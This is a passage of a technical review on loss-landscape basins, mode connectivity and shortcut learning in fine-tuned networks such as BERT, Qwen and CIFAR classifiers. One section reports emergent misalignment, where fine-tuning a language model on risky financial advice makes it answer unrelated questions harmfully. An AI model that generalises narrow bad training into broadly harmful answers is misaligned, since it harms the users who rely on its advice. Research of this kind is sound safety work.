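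Zhao and colleagues found a comparable split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, then trained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, most models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, one group scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among four options. When MMLU made up more than 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around 25 per cent or higher.

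A larger version, Qwen2.5-1.5B, no longer had two groups at 10 per cent. This is similar to the BERT-large models, which had no barriers between them, but it doesn't show that size affects basins and scores in the same way. The MMLU experiment mainly separates models that learned the answer format from models that didn't. It doesn't test distribution shift, since the training data included MMLU questions.

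#### Why two groups don't prove two basins

Bimodal scores can appear without any ridge in the loss surface. For example, the shape-and-background model would produce them if half the runs started with a large weight on shape and the other half with a large weight on background.

The choice of score can also exaggerate a small difference. If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right 67 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, that falls to 1.5 per cent.

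Zhao and colleagues checked whether the split was just an effect of counting whole answers as right or wrong. They took the largest loss on any one token in each answer and averaged it over the test examples. The scores still formed two groups, so the counting method does not by itself explain the split. For the MMLU models with 10 per cent MMLU data, the loss was also bimodal, and a statistical test rejected a single group with $p<0.001$. But loss on test examples is another measure of behaviour, and doesn't show how loss changes between two models' weights. The main experiments do not use loss barriers to compare the groups.

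Juneja and colleagues suggested that basins might explain the bimodal scores reported earlier among CoLA models. This is possible, but someone would have to show that high-scoring models connect to one another and not to low-scoring ones.

### Image classifiers trained on shifted data

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) started two copies of a network from the same weights and trained each on a different dataset. They then measured the loss and accuracy on test images along the straight line between the trained networks' weights, usually repeating the experiment with five seeds. The BERT study instead compared models trained on the same data and tested them under a shift.

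For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Hepburn and colleagues divided the training images into two halves, with equal numbers of each label in some splits and unequal numbers in others. For the balanced split, they kept the order of labels in the training batches the same, so that the difference between runs came from the images. With small batches of 32 images, this difference was enough to produce barriers between deep networks, but networks with one hidden layer usually stayed connected.

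Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the barriers. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for the strength of noise in training:

$$g=\eta\left(\frac{N}{B}-1\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $B$ is the batch size. For 25,000 images and a learning rate of 0.001, increasing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 reduces $g$ from 0.78 to 0.023. With less noise, the two copies take more similar paths. The result fits the evidence that small disturbances early in training can determine which basin a network reaches, but Hepburn and colleagues did not test whether the networks used different strategies.

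#### When loss and accuracy disagree

Their satellite-image experiments show that the result depends on what one measures along the line. They trained two copies of a network on different frequency bands of BigEarthNet, a collection of about 480,000 images of land cover recorded at several light frequencies. The loss barriers were close to zero, but networks on the line between the two copies scored up to 15 per cent worse on test images from both bands. The drop was larger when the frequencies were further apart.

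Performance can therefore decline clearly even when the loss barrier is low. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that training with large batches may have produced sharper minima that generalise less well. Averaging may also have kept the loss low by making the networks less confident, as it may have done for the heuristic BERT models.

Overfitting can also hide a barrier. Some CIFAR-10 networks with three hidden layers had no barrier in test loss between them, yet accuracy fell by about 16 per cent. In a related experiment with different initial weights, Hepburn and colleagues found a barrier in the training loss where the test loss was flat. The original networks had overfitted, so their test loss was already high and the barrier was not visible in it. This problem is less likely to explain the BERT clusters, which also appeared when Juneja and colleagues used training loss.

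#### Shared mistakes

Connected networks made the same mistakes more often. For ResNet-22, pairs of connected networks gave the same wrong answer 19.7 per cent of the time, against 10.5 per cent for pairs trained from different initial weights. The figures for VGG-11 were 19.6 and 11.2 per cent. An ensemble of connected ResNet-22 networks classified 71.2 per cent of test images correctly by majority vote, compared with 77.5 per cent for an ensemble trained from different initial weights.

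The connected networks differed from the others in more than sharing a basin, so the comparison does not establish that networks in one basin use similar strategies. Only the connected networks shared their initial weights. The connected ensembles also included mixtures of two trained networks, which would tend to agree with the networks they came from. A fairer comparison would use only trained networks, with equally similar starting points in both groups. The test images were ordinary, so shared mistakes on them may not reflect a shared shortcut.

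### Language models with the same behaviour

The experiments so far mostly used networks with far fewer than a billion weights. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested connectivity in 18 language models, the largest with about 27 billion weights. They froze each model's weights and learned one vector for each layer, which they added to the layer's output for every input.

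Gröger and colleagues trained these vectors to produce nine behaviours. Four were traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate. The other five involved following a rule, such as copying the input, applying a letter cipher or looking up a word in a table. For each behaviour, they trained vectors with different seeds and then tested five evenly spaced points on the straight line between two sets of vectors. At each point they scored how well the model followed the behaviour on new inputs. This score, called adherence, differs from both loss and ordinary accuracy.

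Across all nine behaviours, the lowest point between the trained solutions from two seeds kept a median of 99 per cent of the gain from training. The median was 98 per cent for the five rule behaviours, 90 per cent for the cipher, 94 per cent for the table and 100 per cent for copying. Moving the same distance from a trained solution in a random direction left none of the gain.

Gröger and colleagues found that the line between the seeds preserved the behaviour even when the trained vectors pointed in very different directions. For traits, the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was as low as 0.13 in one model. The researchers also tested solutions trained on different examples. They trained one set of vectors to make the model answer in French, German or Spanish using the model's own answers, and another set using machine translations.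 Lines between the two sets kept at least 86 per cent of the gain in all 33 combinations of model and language.

This is good evidence that different seeds can find connected solutions that produce the same behaviour in a large model. But every pair of solutions had been trained to do the same thing, so the experiment could not show whether a barrier separates models that solve an ambiguous task in different ways. It is closer to a test of Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, which implies that models that work alike should be connected.

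The small number of trainable parameters also limits the comparison with BERT. The added vectors contain about 40,000 parameters, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. They all act on the same frozen network, so the neurons keep the same order across runs, and two runs have little capacity to develop different internal mechanisms. Full fine-tuning changes many more parameters and could produce barriers that would not appear in this experiment.

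The size of the region that produces a behaviour can change during training. For each of ten behaviours, Gröger and colleagues examined flat slices through three sets of vectors at several checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, and measured the share of each slice where adherence was at least half its peak. The share rose from 0.13 after 449 billion tokens of pretraining to 0.40 in the finished base model, and to about 0.79 after training to follow instructions. Kwok and colleagues found larger barriers on some tasks after longer pretraining. The two results may both be right, because Gröger and colleagues studied added vectors with a fixed behaviour, while Kwok and colleagues studied full fine-tuning.

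### Looking for another minimum

Researchers have also studied whether training can find a safer solution for the same data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. In principle, a model that gives bad answers only on the narrow topic could fit the same training data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find such a model by changing the learning rate during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using low-rank updates to its weights. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others repeatedly lowered and raised it. A temporary rise might push a run from one basin into another.

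They then compared every pair of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large difference in alignment would suggest a better alternative, because the safer run could not simply have learned less from the bad advice. The largest difference was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers, as one would expect if much of it came from noise in the scores. Overall, lower training loss usually went with more misalignment.

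Zhang and colleagues took no measurements along the lines between their runs. They note that all the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that produce similar misalignment, so the result is compatible with several basins. For the one model and one set of bad advice they tested, though, these changes to the schedule were not an easy way to reach a safer basin. They also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a generally misaligned solution is easier to learn and more stable than a narrowly misaligned one. A safer solution may therefore exist even if ordinary training rarely finds it.

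### Connected text classifiers with different shortcuts

The Laya experiments come closer to the original BERT question because Khan and colleagues measured both performance between models and reliance on a shortcut. Each answer option in Laya has a name and a description. The description determines the correct option, but the names usually help too. For a diagnostic set, Khan and colleagues attached the names to the wrong descriptions. If "refund" is paired with a description of a late delivery, for example, a model that relies on names will probably choose the wrong option.

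The original fine-tuned model and its second seed both answered 92.6 per cent of ordinary questions correctly. On the swapped names, they scored about 33 and 37 per cent, and a third seed scored 45 per cent. As with BERT, the runs differed under distribution shift in ways that their ordinary scores did not show, though these differences were much smaller than those on HANS.

Ordinary accuracy dipped by 0.7 percentage points (interval 0.1 to 1.5) on the straight line between the first two seeds. This is weak evidence of a barrier, because the dip amounts to about five of the 743 questions and the low point was only a tenth of the way along the line. Picking the lowest of nine points also makes a small dip likely even when the true accuracy is constant. Khan and colleagues report this test for only one pair of ordinary seeds, so it can't show whether larger dips accompany larger differences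 on swapped names.

They also trained a version of Laya on extra examples with altered option names. This version was right on 82.3 per cent of questions with swapped names, so it relied much less on the shortcut. The line between it and the original model gives a more informative result:

| Position on the line | Accuracy with swapped names | Change in ordinary accuracy from the original |
|---|---|---|
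| Original model | about 33% | 0 |
| Halfway | 70.9% | +0.9 points |
| Retrained model | 82.3% | −0.7 points |

Ordinary accuracy did not dip at any of the points tested along the line, so it gave no reason to divide the line into two basins. The model's response to the shortcut nevertheless changed greatly along the line.

Khan and colleagues report a barrier of 6.8 points for accuracy with swapped names, but this comes from how they define a barrier. They subtract the lowest score between the models from the average of the two endpoint scores, about 57.5 per cent. Even if accuracy rose steadily from 33 to 82 per cent, a model a quarter of the way along would score only 45 per cent and appear to lie in a dip. The halfway model is about 13 points above a straight line between the endpoint scores.

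Measuring the distance between weights would not reveal the difference either. Two ordinary seeds differed by 0.47 per cent of the total size of the weights, and the original and retrained models by 0.51 per cent. Khan and colleagues estimate that only about 3 per cent of the squared length of the change was specific to the new training examples, and this small part changed the model's use of option names. They attribute the rest to variation between seeds, which had little to do with that behaviour.

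This is evidence against treating a shared basin as a sign of a shared strategy, at least when the basin is defined by accuracy. It does not contradict Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, under which connected models can work differently. It also does not directly repeat the BERT study, because the retrained model had different training data and there might still be a barrier in loss where accuracy is flat. All the questions were synthetic, a language model labelled them, and every version started from the same small classifier. Repeating the test with loss as well as accuracy, and with many runs on identical data using different seeds, would show whether this newer model forms clusters like BERT's.

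## Interventions that test for cause

The Laya experiments showed that a model's use of a shortcut can change without a barrier in ordinary accuracy. Where there is a barrier, it might still influence the model's strategy, but experimenters have to intervene to find out, because comparing finished models can't settle the question.

### What a causal test needs

If basins cause strategies, then moving a training run to a different basin and changing nothing else should change the strategy it ends with. Nobody can do exactly this, because the height of the barrier between basins depends on two trained networks and a dataset. Experimenters can change it only indirectly, for example by adding a term to the training loss or starting from different weights, and these changes may affect the strategy in other ways.

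A good test compares two training runs with the same data and starting weights. One run gets a change that alters the loss barrier, and the other gets an equally large change that doesn't. The experimenter must also check that the barrier changed, and then test both models on inputs that expose the shortcut.

Even careful experiments can fail to establish cause. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes an intervention on grokking that mixed internal representations across training examples while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. Earlier versions of the paper called the evidence causal, but the later version calls it only "interventional", because a fully causal claim would require randomly assigning the change and controlling everything else that varies during training.

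A feature can accurately predict a model's behaviour without causing it, so interventions are still needed to test for cause. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines populations of models trained on bracket matching and on forming English questions. Some attention patterns predicted that a model would follow a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar inputs, yet causal tests suggested that these patterns suppressed that behaviour. Loss barriers could likewise predict a model's strategy without helping to produce it.

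### Forcing a barrier between two models

Lubana and colleagues came closest to manipulating a barrier directly. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), is meant to stop a network from using a planted cue. It starts from a network with weights $\theta_C$, trained on 47,500 images of which 60 to 90 per cent have a cue. It then fine-tunes the network for 20 passes using 2,500 clean images as well as the original ones. The training loss has three terms:

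$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CBFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{barrier}}+\frac1K\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories. The clean term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images, which keeps the network accurate when there is no cue.

The barrier term raises the loss between the new network, with weights $\theta$, and the old one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{barrier}}=\mathbb{E}_t\,\Big|\,1-\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}\big((1-t)\,\theta+t\,\theta_C\big)\Big|$$

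At each step, the program picks a random point on the straight line between the two networks, measures the loss there on the original images, and adjusts $\theta$ to bring that loss closer to 1. The term is the difference between the loss and 1, so a loss of 0.2 gives a term of 0.8. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 per cent on the correct label. Without a target, the program could keep raising the loss without limit.

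The invariance term favours ignoring the cue. Let $r(x)$ be the output of the layer just before the head for image $x$. The term compares the average of $r$ over the original images in each category with its average over the clean ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big\|\,\overline{r}_k^{\,\text{original}}-\overline{r}_k^{\,\text{clean}}\Big\|^2$$

If the averages match, the head has less information about whether an image contains a cue. Because the term uses averages, it does not need the same photograph both with and without a cue.

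#### The results

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with boxes when 60 per cent of the original training images had a cue.

| Fine-tuning method | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomised | Object randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

With the cue randomised, accuracy rises from 23.6 to 73.4 per cent, while accuracy on clean images falls by only 1.6 percentage points. The new network is about equally accurate however the cue is changed, and its accuracy is near chance when the object is randomised, so it has almost entirely stopped using the cue.

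CBFT works much less well on CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together indicate the label. With a cue on 90 per cent of the original images, accuracy with the cue randomised is 23.2 per cent after CBFT, compared with 9.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The CBFT network still scores 72.9 per cent when the cue is correct and 28.5 per cent when it is missing. With the object randomised it scores 46.0 per cent, so it identifies the label more accurately from the box alone than from the object alone. Lubana and colleagues describe CBFT networks as completely invariant to the cue, which is not true here.

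#### What the barrier term contributes

Lubana and colleagues repeated the experiment with the barrier or invariance term removed to see what each contributes. This table gives accuracy with the cue randomised, again for original training sets in which 60 per cent of images had the cue.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full CBFT | Without barrier term | Without invariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
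| CIFAR-10 with boxes | 23.6 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100 with boxes | 12.8 | 36.4 | 17.5 | 36.5 |
| Dominoes | 43.8 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 41.8 |

On CIFAR-10, forcing a barrier is not necessary for most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, since 92 per cent of it remains when the barrier term is removed. The network trained without this term still benefits from the cue, scoring 93 per cent when the cue is correct and 75.8 per cent when it is missing. On CIFAR-100, the barrier term matters far more, and using it alone works as well as combining it with the invariance term.

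The CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence than it looks that forcing a barrier changes what a network relies on, because the barrier term also directly penalises reliance on the cue. About 22 per cent of the random points on the line between the two networks fall in the quarter nearest the new one. Raising the loss there mostly means making the new network itself do worse on the original images. A network that follows the cue does very well on those images, so the term penalises it even if no ridge forms along the line.

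The earlier model of a cow's shape and a grassy background shows that a shortcut can be removed without raising the loss along the line between the old and new weights. The model starts with weights $(0,1)$, so it uses only the background. If the clean images have no grass, the clean term requires $w_1=1$. An invariance term that compares the outputs with and without grass requires $w_2=0$. Together they lead to $(1,0)$, which uses only shape and has no barrier separating it from the original model.

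On the original images, the loss at position $t$ on the line from the new model to the old one is

$$c\,(1-t)^2\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2$$

Once $w_1=1$, this becomes $c\,(1-t)^2w_2^2$. The barrier term can raise it only by moving $w_2$ away from zero, which makes the model sensitive to grass again. Deep networks can have real barriers, unlike this linear model, so the example does not predict the CIFAR results, but it shows that the barrier term can work against the purpose of CBFT.

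Something similar may have happened with the Dominoes dataset. When 80 per cent of the original images had a matching clothing picture, the network trained without the invariance term scored 71.3 per cent on photographs alone but 20.1 per cent when the correct clothing appeared beside them. Lubana and colleagues suggest that such networks have become anti-correlated with the cue, meaning they avoid predicting the label it indicates.

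The score with random clothing does not fit this explanation. Random clothing indicates the wrong label nine times out of ten, and avoiding a wrong label does not lower the score. A network whose only response to clothing was to avoid the label it indicates would score about $0.1\times20.1+0.9\times71.3$, or 66 per cent, but the actual score was 22.2 per cent. The network seems to do badly whenever the image contains clothing, which is an easy way to raise the loss on the original images.

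Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) does not isolate the effect of a barrier, because it also uses the original images, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the clean ones. A useful control would penalise low loss on the original images only at the new network, and not at points on the line between it and the original network. If this changed the network's behaviour just as much, the barrier would have added nothing. Another control would force an equally high barrier using images without cues.

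The steering claim of Juneja and colleagues is that existing barriers keep runs from leaving their basins. Even a clean success with CBFT would not fully test this claim, because CBFT pushes a network out of its old region and raises the loss between the two. Success would show that a developer can use the link between barriers and mechanisms, but not that a barrier would have kept the network in its basin during ordinary training.

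### Training the head first

In head-first fine-tuning, the developer trains the head while keeping the rest of the network fixed, and then trains everything. Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed this procedure because training all the weights from the start can distort useful pretrained features. The procedure also brings runs closer together on the loss surface.

The head's training has no separate basins. With two labels, let $h$ be the head's weights, $\varphi$ the fixed features of an example, and $y$ its label, written as $+1$ or $-1$. The loss on that example is

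$$\ell(h)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,h\cdot\varphi}\big)$$

If $p$ is the probability the head gives to the correct label, the curvature of this loss in any direction $v$ is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(v\cdot\varphi)^2$$

The curvature of the loss is never negative, so the loss never forms a ridge between two low points. This also holds with three labels and after averaging over many examples. Runs that start with different random heads therefore train towards much the same solution, so their weights are already similar when they begin to train the whole network.

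When Juneja and colleagues trained the head first and then fine-tuned BERT on MNLI (appendix K), they found a single group with a slight outlier instead of separate clusters. They describe the accompanying shift in HANS lexical-overlap scores as slight, but still suggest that this method may help partly by avoiding certain basins.

#### Why this counts against a strong causal claim

Removing the barriers hardly changed the distribution of HANS scores. If a model's basin determined its strategy, models in one basin should use the same strategy and have similar scores, so removing the barriers should have removed most of the variation. Most of the variation among BERT models evidently persists without large barriers.

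This agrees with the original clusters, in which the label accounted for only about 29 per cent of the variation in HANS accuracy. That figure came from comparing models after ordinary training. The head-first experiment goes further by changing the training procedure, and it largely removes the clusters.

#### How a weaker causal claim survives

The shift that one should expect is small even if basins do have some effect. Weighting the HANS averages of the two original clusters by their sizes gives an overall average, in per cent, of

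$$0.88\times30.1+0.12\times9.6\approx27.6$$

If head-first training moved every run into the larger cluster and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only 2.5 percentage points and the standard deviation would fall from about 12.3 to 11.0 points. Both changes would look small on a histogram. The clearest sign would be fewer models with very low scores, so counting those models would test the claim better than judging the whole distribution by eye.

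All the runs might also share a basin whose models still use a shortcut. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) explains that a linear classifier trained on fixed features tends to favour simple ones, including features that only happen to correlate with the label. Starting from such a head could steer every run towards the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues found that head-first fine-tuning did not stop models from relying on the box cue in CIFAR-10. When the cue was randomised, accuracy was 21.0 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

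Besides changing the barriers, the experiment removes the differences between the random initial heads, which on the common-cause account may decide which features a model learns early. If these differences decided most of the outcome, head-first training should have made the HANS scores much more uniform. The small shift is therefore also some evidence against this version of the common-cause account. The order of the training examples still differed between runs and may explain much of the remaining variation.

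A better-controlled experiment would give one group of runs the same random head and vary only the data order, and give a second group the same data order and vary only the random head. Measuring loss barriers and HANS scores in both groups would show whether the same source of randomness produces both the barriers and the differences in HANS scores.

### Copying an internal representation

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally before giving an answer. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) changed this representation directly and tested how this affected later generalisation.

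During pretraining, 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed learned about 5,175 cities from strings such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The strings never gave the cities' coordinates, so the networks had to work out the map from relations between cities.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on the new task of finding the angle between two line segments, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Each out-of-distribution test example mixed cities from the two groups. An answer within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct, so guessing scores 0.06 and always giving the best single answer scores 0.10.

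The final pretraining losses were within a 5 per cent band, but scores on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 of the 278 networks scored above 0.205, Yang and Park's threshold for generalisation. The median score on new examples from the familiar groups was 0.89, so most of the differences did not show up in ordinary performance.

The remaining differences in loss do not explain the range. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the checkpoint where the loss on held-out data first reached about 0.960, and scores still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. They also fine-tuned each of 43 randomly chosen networks with ten seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in scores. In the BERT study, by contrast, only the fine-tuning seed varied.

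#### The oracle control

To test whether a good representation is enough, Yang and Park gave some networks the true coordinates of each city. They used a trained linear map to turn the two coordinates into 128 numbers, which they added to the network's internal representation throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score on mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

The coordinates might have helped just by giving each city a consistent marker. To test this, Yang and Park gave other networks coordinates that had been shuffled among the cities. These networks scored 0.87 on the familiar groups but only 0.17 on mixed groups, no better than networks without coordinates. The improvement therefore came from the correct coordinates, not just from having additional input.

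This control comes close to the causal standard because both groups received equally large changes, but only one received the right map. It shows that the right representation is enough for good generalisation in this task. However, the map supplies information that an ordinary network has to infer, so the result does not show that natural differences between seeds affect generalisation through the same mechanism.

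#### Representations and outputs

For a more realistic test, Yang and Park copied the representation of a network that generalised well, the teacher, into two that generalised poorly. They trained each recipient to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}=\big\|h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\big\|^2$$

where $h_5$ is the representation after the fifth of six layers. They did this first on pretraining text, without examples of the angle task. They then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task while continuing to apply the copying term.

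A comparison group learned to imitate the teacher's outputs instead of its representation, using the same text and number of steps. The scores on mixed groups were:

| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copy outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Copy outputs, with five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Copy representation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Output copying brought the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's. The share of cases in which recipient and teacher ranked the same next character highest rose from 81 per cent to 83 and 84 per cent. But the recipients did not generalise any better after fine-tuning. Training them to keep their own original representations did not help either, so a penalty on internal change does not explain the gain.

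In a wider test, Yang and Park copied representations from 274 teachers into one recipient. Teachers that scored higher when fine-tuning limited changes to their representations tended to produce higher recipient scores (correlation 0.70). In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the gains did not rise with the teachers' ordinary fine-tuning scores (correlation −0.21). Yang and Park explain that ordinary fine-tuning can reshape a representation, so the resulting score is a poor measure of the representation's original quality.

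Copying a teacher's representation could also supply a connection that pretraining left out. Yang and Park trained some networks on strings that never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these networks scored above 0.205 on mixed groups. Copying a representation from a teacher trained on mixed strings raised one network's score from 0.080 to 0.320, while copying the teacher's outputs instead gave a score of 0.078.

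These results are much better evidence of cause than the correlation among the 278 seeds, but they do not identify which property of the representation matters. Simple summaries of its geometry barely predicted later scores. The recipients also still scored far below the 0.90 that networks reached with the true coordinates.

#### Replication in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each has ten public versions that differ only in their pretraining seed. The training text stated which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included the question of which country they lived in. Yang and Park tested the models on this two-step question for the other 160.

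Ordinary fine-tuning gave the weakest version of Pythia-160M a score of 0.222. Copying a stronger version's representation from layer 10 of 12 raised the score to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control that used the model's own original representation as the target. Copying from layer 2 did no better than this control.

One experiment with Pythia-410M used two teachers and two recipients, copying the teacher's representations at layer 20 or 22 of 24 with three strengths of the copying term. Copying representations beat the own-representation control in 22 of the 24 settings. One recipient's score rose from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and the other's from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Copying outputs again had little effect, even though the recipients then matched their teacher on 92 to 96 per cent of next tokens.

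The replication makes it less likely that the result depends on the artificial map of cities, but it also used an artificial task, and its result was sensitive to the settings. An earlier trial on Pythia-410M at layers 8 and 12, with stronger copying, showed no advantage over the control, so Yang and Park tried deeper layers and weaker copying. They also reported each model's best score during fine-tuning, which somewhat favours any treatment whose scores fluctuate.

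#### Whether barriers only accompany representations

Yang and Park's experiments support the view that representations are a cause of generalisation, but they did not measure basins or barriers, so they do not show how a representation affects the loss surface. The barrier might be only a by-product of the representation, as in the common-cause accounts. Alternatively, copying a representation might move a network into a different basin, which helps to keep the new strategy in place.

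One result is weak evidence against the second possibility. When Yang and Park stopped the copying term before fine-tuning, one recipient's score reached 0.20 but then fell to 0.13, and the other's reached only 0.10. If the copied representation had placed the network in a basin that trapped it, the improvement should have lasted. But these were single runs, and the copying may not have moved the networks far enough to enter a new basin.

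Across the 278 networks, those that generalised better tended to change their weights less during fine-tuning (correlation −0.40). A network with a better representation may need to change its weights less to learn the new task. Larger weight changes could then lead to larger barriers even if the barriers had no effect on the strategy. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, small early changes affected both barriers and representations, which also fits a common cause.

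Copying a representation could also help separate the two explanations. An experimenter could fine-tune the same poor network with and without a copied representation, then measure the barrier between the two resulting networks. Both would start from the same pretrained weights, so differences in the order of their neurons should be less of a problem. Repeating the copying with a loss term that keeps the barrier low would show whether the barrier is necessary. If the network still learned to generalise, the representation could change its strategy without a barrier. If it failed only when the term was added, the case for basins as a cause would be much stronger.
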